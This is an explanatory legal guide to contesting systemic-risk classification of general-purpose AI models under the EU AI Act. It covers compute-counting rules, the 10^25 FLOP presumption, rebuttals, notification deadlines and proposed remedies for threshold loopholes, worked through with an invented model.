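# Contesting the systemic-risk classification of general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act

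## What the AI Act presumes about large models and what a provider can contest

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts begin to apply on different dates. Most of its articles concern AI systems, meaning products that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, the large language models and image generators that one company trains and many others build into their products. Every provider of such a model must document it and follow a copyright policy. If the Act classifies the model as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the provider must also look for large-scale dangers and reduce them.

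The Act identifies systemic-risk models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. If training a model takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single calculations such as multiplying two decimal numbers), the Act presumes that the model matches the most capable in existence and classifies it as posing systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, and may include arguments that its model is an exception. The provider has to persuade only the Commission, which has sole power to enforce the Act's chapter on general-purpose models (Chapter V) and does so through its AI Office.

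### How Article 51 ties capability to risk

Article 3 of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different downstream systems. The definition applies however the provider releases the model, but it excludes models still in research, development or prototyping until they reach the market. The same article defines the provider as whoever develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for money or for free. A provider can be based outside the EU.

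That definition contains no numerical threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the computation used to train a model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on a large amount of data. The criterion is only indicative, so a model that meets it may still be too narrow to count as general-purpose, and one that falls short may be general enough. The systemic-risk threshold is a hundred times higher, which leaves a wide range of general-purpose models that are not presumed to pose systemic risk.

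Under Article 3(64), a model has high-impact capabilities if its abilities "match or exceed" those "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act lists no tasks and sets no score. Because the standard is relative, a model that is among the most advanced one year can fall behind the next, even if it has not changed.

For a risk to be systemic, Article 3(65) requires it to be specific to a general-purpose model's high-impact capabilities. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, gives examples: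 lower barriers to developing chemical or biological weapons, difficulty controlling autonomous models, and harmful discrimination or disinformation on a large scale.

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". The legal test is therefore capability, and training compute serves only as a basis for presuming it. Under paragraph 2, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities unless the provider shows otherwise. According to Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, but the full range of what a model can do may become clear only after its release. Training compute was "one of the relevant approximations" for capability at the time of the Act, and lawmakers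 used it to set an initial threshold that the Commission can later change.

Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission can also designate a model if it decides that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the quality or size of the training data, the number of business and end users, the kinds of input and output, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. Designation covers models that are below the compute threshold but still matter, perhaps because of their reach or because of scaffolding, the software that lets a model work through a task in steps.

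Article 51(1)(a) does not mention compute, so on its wording a model that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train and matched the best models in the world would already be in the systemic-risk class, with no presumption and no decision. But until the European Commission adopts further benchmarks or indicators, its guidelines base the duty to notify on compute thresholds alone. In practice, such a model would probably enter the class by designation. This could become common if developers keep getting more capability out of the same amount of compute.

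### What hangs on the status

All providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, give information to the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers established outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

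The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level, including their sources" (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*), whether they stem from the model's development, release or use. It must document serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report them to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Finally, it must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

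The provider must assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, not only before launch. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that life begins at the start of the large pre-training run, the main stage of training in which the model acquires its general abilities. Anything the same provider later develops from that run counts as the same model. A provider can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook, or by other means that it must justify to the Commission.

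Systemic-risk classification adds more obligations for open-source providers than for others, because they lose exemptions as well as taking on the four Article 55 duties. Without that classification, a provider need not keep the documentation for authorities, prepare the documentation for downstream companies or appoint an EU representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence, does not monetise it, and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public. The copyright policy and the summary of training content are required of open-source providers in either case.

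Article 52, which sets out the classification procedure, also requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information.

### Four objections, two of them rebuttals

A hypothetical language model is dense, meaning that it uses all of its 100 billion parameters to process every piece of text. Its provider trained it on 15 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), including synthetic data that the provider generated and kept private. The computation that counts towards the threshold totals about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 10% above it.

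The model's provider might first dispute which computation belongs in the total. If some of those operations do not count and the true figure is 9 × 10^24, the presumption does not arise and the provider has nothing to notify or rebut. The provider must still monitor the count during and after training, and the Commission can still designate the model.

A provider can also object that its model is not general-purpose. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10^24 FLOP. If transcription is the only thing the model does competently, it is not general-purpose, even though it meets the indicative criterion by producing text and using ten times the 10^23 FLOP figure. The guidelines reach the same result for models that only upscale images, generate music, play chess or simulate the weather. These examples all use 10^24 FLOP,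 but the reasoning does not depend on the amount. A pure transcription model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would also fall outside Article 51 and the rest of Chapter V, which apply only to general-purpose models. The objection fails for a language model that drafts letters, writes code and answers questions about chemistry, even if its answers are much worse than those of its rivals.

The provider may instead accept that the model is general-purpose and over the threshold, but argue that it still lacks high-impact capabilities. On this argument, the presumption is wrong for this model because its capabilities do not match those of the most advanced models, despite the computation used to train it. Systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot present it. This is the obvious argument to try for the invented model, because it is so close to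 the threshold.

The provider may instead concede the capabilities and argue that the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. This is harder to picture, since the Act treats high capability as the source of the risk, but Article 52(2) plainly allows for it. Read literally, the paragraph covers only this case, in which a model meets the capability condition but, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a provider can also argue that the model lacks the capabilities.

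Only these last two arguments, that the model lacks high-impact capabilities and that it poses no systemic risk, are rebuttals under Article 52(2). The provider submits them with its notification, and the Commission accepts or rejects them in a reasoned decision. A provider that considers its model under the compute threshold or too narrow for Chapter V submits nothing, and nobody rules on its view in advance. If it is wrong, the Commission can designate the model and fine the provider for failing to notify. A provider unsure of its compute count may therefore prefer to notify and argue about capabilities.

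### The guidelines, the Digital Omnibus and the dates

Much of this procedure depends on the guidelines, which do not bind providers. They set out the European Commission's interpretation of the Act, on which it will base its enforcement, though it will still assess each model case by case. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider can argue that the Commission has misread Article 51 or 52, but it would have to make that argument to the Commission first and might wait years for a judgment. A provider that relies on the guidelines has a good idea of how the Commission will act, but the Court might disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

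The Commission approved the content of the guidelines on 18 July 2025, after a public consultation that spring. Formal adoption was to follow once they had been translated into all EU languages, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The text is now available in all 24. The Commission has promised to review the guidelines as technology and markets change, but does not appear to have amended them. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists Commission guidelines up to 20 July 2026 and includes only the July 2025 text for general-purpose models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has also published answers to frequent questions, including how compute thresholds relate to systemic-risk classification.

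The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026 and postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not amend Articles 51 and 52, or any other article between 50 and 56. In Article 56, it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. In Article 3, it rewrote the definition of a safety component and added two definitions for smaller companies, but did not change the definitions of a general-purpose model, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission also keeps its power to adjust the compute threshold.

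The Omnibus also left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. They are set out on the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The duties, including notification and the Article 55 obligations, have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year, the AI Office offered informal collaboration and promised not to hold incomplete implementation against companies that had signed the Code of Practice. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, began on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line.

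## Counting the training compute

A provider first has to work out whether its model's training compute exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2). The article gives no method for counting compute, so the European Commission set one out in an annex to its guidelines. The provider does the counting itself and must make its first estimate before the large pre-training run begins.

Recital 111 of the Act names pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset) as activities that count towards the total. The Commission decided that a complete list was not feasible because training methods vary widely and change quickly. As a general rule, it asks providers to count all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This always includes computation that directly changes the model's parameters.

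This cumulative count applies only to systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, the Commission counts only the computation that directly changes parameters, so a single model can have two totals.

### What belongs in the total

The European Commission sorts the common cases as follows.

| Computation | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes | They change the model's parameters directly |
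| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The provider needed the whole batch to find the samples it kept |
| Training other weights that the provider merges into the model or starts from | Yes | The new model inherits what those weights learned |
| Generating publicly accessible synthetic data | No | It may be impossible to tell from other public data |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
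| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | They help only through the lessons that people learn |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No | None given |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | None given |
| Recomputing activations to save memory | No | None given |

Distillation means training a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate another, called the parent or teacher. A reward model scores answers so that training can favour the better ones. Activations are intermediate results, which training software often discards to save memory and computes again later. Recomputing them only repeats work already counted.

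A likely reason for leaving out auxiliary models is that nobody can reliably work out how much of a model's ability comes from the computation used to train them. This point comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that does not represent the Commission's position. The same difficulty applies to the parent model in distillation.

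Providers must count the compute used to generate samples they later discard, but not the compute used in failed experiments, and the two can be hard to tell apart. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. If it tries out a way of generating data, dislikes the results and throws everything away, it counts nothing. A provider that went through several rounds and kept a little data from the last would have to decide whether the earlier rounds were experiments or part of one long selection process.

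### Two formulas

Providers may use any method of estimation, and the European Commission describes two. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of graphics processing units (GPUs) or other chips, and L is how long they ran, in seconds. H is the peak theoretical performance of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips achieved. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the provider used a mix of chip types, H is a weighted average.

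One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. At a peak of 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (TFLOP/s) and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the training used about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Utilisation is the hardest of the four values to know in advance, because chips are idle much of the time until data arrives or an earlier step finishes. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

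The architecture-based approach works from the model's design. For large dense language models built on the transformer, the standard architecture, the approximation is:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the total number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. When the model processes a token (the forward pass), each parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass) takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. D includes repeats. In another of the Commission's examples, a model that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times has a D of about 10 trillion.

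This formula ignores the extra work of relating the tokens in a long text to one another. The Commission therefore restricts it to models with far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in their input context. As worded, the test excludes almost nothing, since one twelfth of a million-token context is only about 83,000. A comparison by Erben and colleagues is a more useful guide. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the short formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They recommend a finer formula for models that train mainly on sequences of more than 100,000 tokens.

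Developers often train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers because chips process them faster, but under both approaches the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. In the hardware formula, H must therefore be the chip's peak speed for the number format the provider used, which is roughly twice as high for 8-bit as for 16-bit numbers.

### The invented model, worked through

The invented model is dense, so the short formula applies. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, pre-training takes

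6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

On that figure alone, the model would be 10% below the threshold. But the provider made part of the training data with a larger model, which has 400 billion parameters and generated 2 trillion tokens in all, including those that the provider rejected. Generating text requires only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, so this adds

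2 × 4 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The total is 1.06 × 10^25 FLOP, excluding the computation the generator spent reading its prompts. The provider reports this to two significant figures as 1.1 × 10^25. The total depends heavily on the share of generated tokens the provider kept. If it had wanted 2 trillion usable tokens and kept only one in ten, generation alone would have taken 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the threshold.

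If the synthetic data is publicly accessible, the 1.6 × 10^24 is not counted. The total is then 9.0 × 10^24 and the presumption does not arise, although the model and its capabilities are the same.

The provider can check the pre-training figure against its hardware. Suppose it used 4,096 GPUs, each with a peak of 989 TFLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. They would perform about 1.62 × 10^18 operations per second in total, so 9.0 × 10^24 operations should have taken about 64 days. If the logs show 64 days but a utilisation of 45%, the hardware formula gives 1.01 × 10^25, which puts pre-training alone over the threshold.

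### Cases that the annex leaves open

A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters among many sub-networks and uses only a few of them for each token. The European Commission offers its short formula for dense models and defines P as the total number of parameters, which would greatly overstate the compute here. Erben and colleagues count only the parameters that are active for each token. The Commission's more general method, which multiplies the number of passes by the operations in each pass, gives the same result. For a model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, counting only the active parameters gives 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the figure from counting all of them.

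Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model from existing models. If ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP to train become the experts in a new one, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest, because combining old abilities does not necessarily create new ones. Under the Commission's rule on merged and reused weights, the provider adds up all ten, for a total of 10^26 FLOP.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes large numbers of trial answers, called rollouts, and training then favours the ones that score well. The training step plainly counts. The Commission does not mention rollouts, but they contribute to the model's capabilities and closely resemble private synthetic data, so they probably count under the general rule, even those that score badly. Erben and colleagues would also include them, because they depend on the model's current state and are of little use for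 training anything else. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that left out the self-play would miss more than 99% of the computation.

In a close case, the compute used to generate rollouts could put a model over the threshold. Suppose the invented model used public synthetic data, then generated 1.5 trillion tokens of rollouts during reinforcement learning and trained on all of them. Training on the rollouts adds 9 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 9.9 × 10^24, just under the threshold. Generating them adds another 3 × 10^23, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

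The exemption for distillation covers the compute used to train the parent model, but does not clearly cover the compute used to run the parent to teach the student. If the parent writes private training text, its forward passes count as compute for generating synthetic data. If it instead supplies its own probabilities for each next token, the general rule suggests that its forward passes also count, and Erben and colleagues would count them. A parent with 400 billion parameters would use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to process all 15 trillion tokens of the invented model's data, more than the student's own training used.

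A provider may also not know how much compute went into making its data if it bought the data or generated it with a closed model whose size is secret. The answers in UltraFeedback, a dataset for preference training, came from 17 models, many of them closed. Where precise information is missing, the Commission accepts approximations as long as the provider describes how it made them.

Erben and colleagues would avoid this difficulty by leaving out reusable synthetic data. A developer can store it, share it and train different models on it, so they see generating it as dataset creation. On their count, the invented model stays at 9.0 × 10^24. They acknowledge, however, that Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation, and the Commission has followed the recital.

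### When the error margin straddles the threshold

The European Commission accepts an estimate of training compute if, in the provider's best judgement, the true figure is within 30% of the reported one. It allows this margin because precise totals are hard to obtain, especially before training is complete. The provider must still document its method, assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

For a reported 1.1 × 10^25, the 30% margin runs from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, so the true figure could be below the threshold. The provider must still notify, and cannot subtract 30% to avoid doing so, because the duty depends on the estimated value. The margin only describes how accurate that value must be. For the version with public synthetic data, the estimate is 9.0 × 10^24, so the provider need not notify yet, even though the margin reaches 1.2 × 10^25.

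The Commission also expects a notification when a model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold, so a provider whose estimate is just under it may still need to notify. If the estimate is 9.9 × 10^24, with errors equally likely in both directions, the model has nearly an even chance of being over the threshold. The Commission has not said how high the probability must be, so notifying is probably the safer choice.

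### Measuring twice, and checking from outside

The choice of formula can matter more than the margin. Erben and colleagues compared hardware-based and architecture-based estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with wide variation. If the estimate from the invented provider's GPU records were 1.4 times the figure from the short formula, pre-training would come to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP, and publishing the synthetic data would no longer bring the model under the threshold. The Commission lets a provider report either figure if the provider believes it is accurate enough.

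Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and compare their geometric mean (the square root of their product) with the threshold. In this example the mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, which is still above the threshold. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of activities that together make up less than 20% of the total. The invented model's synthetic data, at 15%, would qualify. The Commission has adopted neither proposal.

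They would recommend the hardware-based method to a regulator that had to choose one. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model's design, but it cannot distinguish between activities that run on the same chips. A provider that runs evaluations on its training cluster would need the architecture-based approach, or separate hardware, to exclude compute that does not count.

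The study is less encouraging about verification. The easiest check is to compare the two estimates with each other and with the energy used in training. But the estimates can differ by a factor of two even when a provider reports honestly, so Erben and colleagues suggest treating a gap as evidence of non-compliance only when it is implausibly large, such as more than tenfold. A provider that invented a consistent set of figures would pass this check. Cloud companies' billing and performance records could expose the false figures, but about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and a provider can split its training between several clouds or own one itself. Regulators could also roughly estimate compute from benchmark scores and investigate models that perform suspiciously well for the compute their providers reported.

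Training runs that a provider never declares are even harder to find. The study considers identity checks on large cloud customers, like those banks use against money laundering, and a map of the world's large computing clusters. It is unclear whether the AI Act gives the Commission the legal authority for identity checks or for access to cloud records. Whistleblowers could help sooner, because the Act already extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report violations.

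These checks might reveal that a provider had reported only a tenth of its compute, but they could hardly distinguish 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP from 1.06 × 10^25. For a model this close to the threshold, the Commission must rely mostly on the provider's own records, which it can demand to see.

### The loopholes and the proposed remedies

A developer can also follow the counting rules and still produce a very capable model under the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that make this possible. Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the guidelines came out, and the Commission has since addressed some of their concerns.

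Fine-tuning is the least troubling way to avoid the compute threshold under EU law. A developer might train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it through extensive fine-tuning, but under Recital 111 that computation counts toward the total. Pistillo and Villalobos were unsure whether small amounts of fine-tuning would also count. The European Commission has resolved this by counting all computation that changes parameters.

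Model expansion means adding new parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it, which takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. The Commission counts the compute used to produce the original weights, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work into two stages that are each below 10^25. But expansion still saves compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at 20% to 76% and propose a lower threshold for expanded models, of 5 × 10^24 or, more cautiously, 2 × 10^24. Much of their evidence comes from small models such as BERT and GPT-2 Medium, so the saving for a model near 10^25 is uncertain.

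Distillation leaves a larger gap. A developer could train a teacher model far above the threshold, never release it, and sell a student model trained with much less compute. The Commission's annex now confirms that the teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total. Pistillo and Villalobos propose automatically covering every student of an above-threshold teacher. They also propose lowering the threshold to 10^24 FLOP for models that reuse other models, because they assume reuse can save up to 90% of the compute.

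That assumption is probably too generous as a general rule. In their own data on distilled language models, the best students matched ordinary models with 60% less compute, a factor of 2.5. Several of the figures near ten come from reinforcement-learning agents, or compare the sizes of student and teacher without establishing that the student is equally good. Covering every student would also bring in small models meant for phones, which may be far from the most advanced. Still, a 60% saving would bring a model that would otherwise take 2 × 10^25 FLOP under the threshold.

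The fourth technique is to use more computation each time the model answers a question. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer can replace about 100 times more training. None of this extra computation counts, because Recital 111 covers only computation before deployment. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the 10^25 cutoff may miss what makes reasoning models capable, unless regulators read "cumulative" very broadly. Counting reinforcement learning and its rollouts would address part of that concern, but would still leave out computation during use.

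Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra computation a model uses per answer into its training equivalent. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used a thousand times the normal amount per answer would count as 10^26. This would be difficult to apply, because the conversion rate varies between tasks and the companies that build on a model often decide how long it works on an answer. Erben and colleagues exclude this computation because it happens downstream. Its extra cost also recurs with every request, so few developers would rely on it just to avoid the rules.

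The annex may have given providers another way to lower their compute count. The Commission does not say when synthetic data must become public to be left out of the count, or whether a provider may publish its own data for that purpose. If it may, the hypothetical provider could drop below the threshold by releasing its 2 trillion tokens, but its competitors could then use them.

A provider that uses one of these routes avoids the presumption, but the Commission can still designate its model. Erben and colleagues rely on designation to catch smaller models that pose systemic risks, and it makes the loopholes less serious than they first appear. But the Commission has to notice the model and justify the designation, whereas a provider whose model is above the threshold has to notify the Commission itself.

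## When and how to notify the Commission

A provider whose estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the requirement, or after "it becomes known that it will be met" (Article 52(1), European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026). A provider that has its figures ready sooner should not wait for the two-week deadline.

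### The two triggers

The two triggers can fall months apart. Suppose the invented provider generates all its synthetic data first, using 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its total passes 10^25 FLOP when pre-training has used 8.4 × 10^24 of the planned 9.0 × 10^24, on about day 60 of 64. The provider's two weeks start earlier, when it knows from its plans that the model will cross the threshold. If they started only at the crossing, the Commission might first hear of the model ten days after pre-training had finished.

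Recital 112 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* gives in full, explains the reasons for early notification. Training takes considerable planning, including allocating compute in advance, so providers can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold. Early notice helps the AI Office anticipate which systemic-risk models are coming to market and lets providers start talking to the Office. This matters most for models planned as open source, because the necessary measures may be harder to take after release.

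Paragraphs 30 to 32 of the European Commission's guidelines set out the procedure. If a provider's estimate before pre-training meets the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If not, it must keep monitoring both its actual and its expected compute use, and notify the Commission if the forecast rises to the threshold.

Suppose the provider had instead planned the version with public synthetic data, at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and had not notified the Commission. On 10 June it decides to add reinforcement learning that will bring the total to 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The notification is due by 24 June, even if the extra training does not start until August.

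The same could happen after release, since the Commission treats everything the provider later develops from one pre-training run as the same model. Recital 111 counts only computation "prior to deployment", so a provider might argue that later training doesn't count. The Commission would probably disagree, because it asks providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission also explains in its answers to frequent questions that a version sold under a new name is not necessarily a new model. This helps providers, because one notification should then normally cover every release from the same run.

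A company that modifies another provider's systemic-risk model may also have to notify the Commission. If the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, the Commission will normally treat the company as the provider of the modified model and presume that the model has high-impact capabilities. For the invented model, a third is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company does not know the original compute and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of the threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

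### When a provider knows

The Commission's "reasonably likely" test sets a lower standard than the Act, under which the deadline runs from when it becomes "known" that the model will meet the threshold. Only the Court of Justice could settle whether the guidelines go further than Article 52(1) allows.

Erben and colleagues tried to find when in development a provider can be sure enough. Their timeline starts with infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months before training, when the developer has a rough idea of the model's size and knows the maximum compute it could use. Architectural design follows at 1 to 3 months before training, and scaling experiments, which test the design before the full run, at 2 to 6 weeks. Between two weeks and a few days before training, the developer settles the configuration and commits the chips.

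One recommendation is that developers notify the Commission when they commit to a training run, because they can then estimate the compute reliably but have not yet spent most of it. The exact figure is available only once training ends, typically two to six months later, which is too late for preventive oversight.

These dates are rough, and the study is not consistent about them. Its executive summary puts sufficient certainty at one to three weeks before pre-training, but puts the final decision on compute earlier, at three to four weeks before. Developers keep their schedules private, so Erben and colleagues relied on limited public information and informal conversations with employees. The researchers ask regulators to set clear standards for "reasonable certainty". The guidelines mention planning and the allocation of compute, but do not identify the step at which a provider is certain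 enough.

The right time to notify is even harder to determine for a developer that trains continuously, adding compute to an existing model without planning a separate run. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a developer notify the Commission when it commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period.

### What to send, and how

The notification must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the requirement. For the compute threshold, the European Commission expects in particular the estimated compute in FLOP, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations.

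The provider in the example would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, describe its calculations for pre-training and synthetic data, and explain that it has estimated how many generated tokens it will reject. If a model were closer to the threshold, at 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, its provider would report 1.0 × 10^25. The rounded figure would make the model appear to be exactly at the threshold when it is over it, so the description should include the unrounded figure.

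Erben and colleagues would require more detail so that the regulator could check the estimate. Providers would report the number and type of chips for each phase, the expected utilisation, the number format, the shortest and longest plausible training times, and a timetable. They would also make a second, fuller submission when training ends and a third when the model is final. The Commission has not made these proposals part of the notification. The hypothetical provider still has a reason to volunteer some of the detail, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold when it assesses a rebuttal.

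Providers must file notifications through EU SEND, a platform for sending confidential documents, according to the European Commission's page for providers. The Commission supplies a template, an explanatory notice in all the EU's official languages and technical instructions. Either the provider or its authorised representative can file. A provider based outside the EU does not have to appoint a representative until just before it places the model on the market, so it may not have one when the notification is due.

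### The invented provider's calendar

| Date | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The provider approves a compute plan with an estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | It knows that the model will meet the threshold, and the two weeks begin |
| 15 March | Last day to notify | Any rebuttal is due with the notification |
| Day 60 of pre-training | The running total passes 10^25 FLOP | The systemic-risk duties begin, on the Commission's reading |
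| August | Training ends | The provider can test the finished model |
| October | The provider releases the model in the EU | The model is on the market |

This calendar assumes that the plan approved on 1 March fixes the model's size, its data and the chips. If management had approved only a budget, and the engineers were still choosing between 60 and 100 billion parameters, the provider could reasonably say that it did not yet know whether it would have to notify the Commission. The 60-billion-parameter version would need about 7.0 × 10^24 FLOP, including the synthetic data, and would not require notification.

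### Arguing before there is a model

Under Article 52(2), a provider may present its arguments "with its notification". For the invented provider, that means by 15 March, about five months before it has a finished model to test. The Commission accepts that a provider may have to argue in advance that its model "will not have" high-impact capabilities, using the information it has at the time, including forecasts of benchmark results. Erben and colleagues thought this would be difficult before the model exists, and suggested comparing its architecture or functions with those of existing models.

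The timing also affects what the provider has to prove, because the Commission will assess whether the model is among the most advanced available at the time of notification. The hypothetical provider must therefore compare a model it will release in October with those available in March, although competing models will probably have improved by then.

The provider in this example cannot wait for test results before notifying the European Commission, because it would miss the deadline, but it may be able to send them later. The Commission says in its answers that it "may take into account new information" submitted after the notification, in line with the provider's right to good administration. The Commission's decision may also allow for uncertainty in the evidence and set conditions for a future reassessment. The provider could therefore file forecasts in March and add benchmark results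 in August, two months before release. But Article 52 sets no date for the Commission's decision, so the results might come too late to influence it.

It is less clear whether a provider can file its first arguments after the notification. The Commission's answer refers to new information, which most naturally means further support for a case already made. If the invented provider sent only its compute figure in March and decided to contest the classification in August, the Commission could cite the words "with its notification" and refuse to consider the arguments. The provider could not rely on Article 52(5) either, because it gives a right to request reassessment only for models designated under Article 52(4). A provider that might want to contest the classification should include its arguments in the notification, even if they are provisional, and list the results it will send later.

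### Models that are not yet on the market

Requiring a notification in March for a model that will not be released until October seems to conflict with the Act's scope. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models still in research or development, and Article 2(8) exempts all research, testing and development before market release from the Act. The developer may not yet be a provider, because it has not placed the model on the market. The IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, states that the Act covers only models on the EU market.

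Taken literally, these provisions would postpone notification until the model's release. The "will be met" trigger would still matter for a model already on the market that its provider plans to train further. But Recital 112 would make little sense, because the AI Office cannot anticipate the arrival of a model already on the market. A recital cannot override an article, but it is good evidence of what lawmakers meant.

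The European Commission acknowledged the problem in its early questions and answers on general-purpose models. It accepted Article 2(8) as the general rule, but considered that some duties concern the development of models intended for the market. Its examples were notification, training documentation, and the Article 55 duty to assess risks from development. It promised to clarify this further, but the guidelines contain no significant explanation, as the law firm Orrick pointed out in *EU Commission* (2025).

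The two sets of provisions are consistent if the exclusion applies to research models that never reach the market, while the Act applies to models meant for sale from the planning stage onward. The European Commission seems to read them this way, since it asks for notification of systemic-risk models "to be placed on the EU market". The duty to notify would then depend on the developer's intentions. The hypothetical provider plans an October release, so it must notify in March. A developer that trained the same model purely for research would not have to notify until it decided to sell the model, and its two weeks would presumably run from that decision. The Commission has not explained what a developer should do while it is undecided.

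A provider may have to notify the Commission even about a model it only uses in-house. In the Commission's view, internal use counts as placing a model on the market at least when it is essential for a product or service offered to others in the EU, or when it affects people's rights.

### Failing to notify

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that the provider should have reported, it may designate the model under Article 52(1). According to the Commission's guidelines, the provider's duties then date back to the moment the model met the condition for classification. For the invented model, that is day 60 of pre-training. A designation under Article 52(4), based on the criteria in Annex XIII, takes effect only when the Commission informs the provider.

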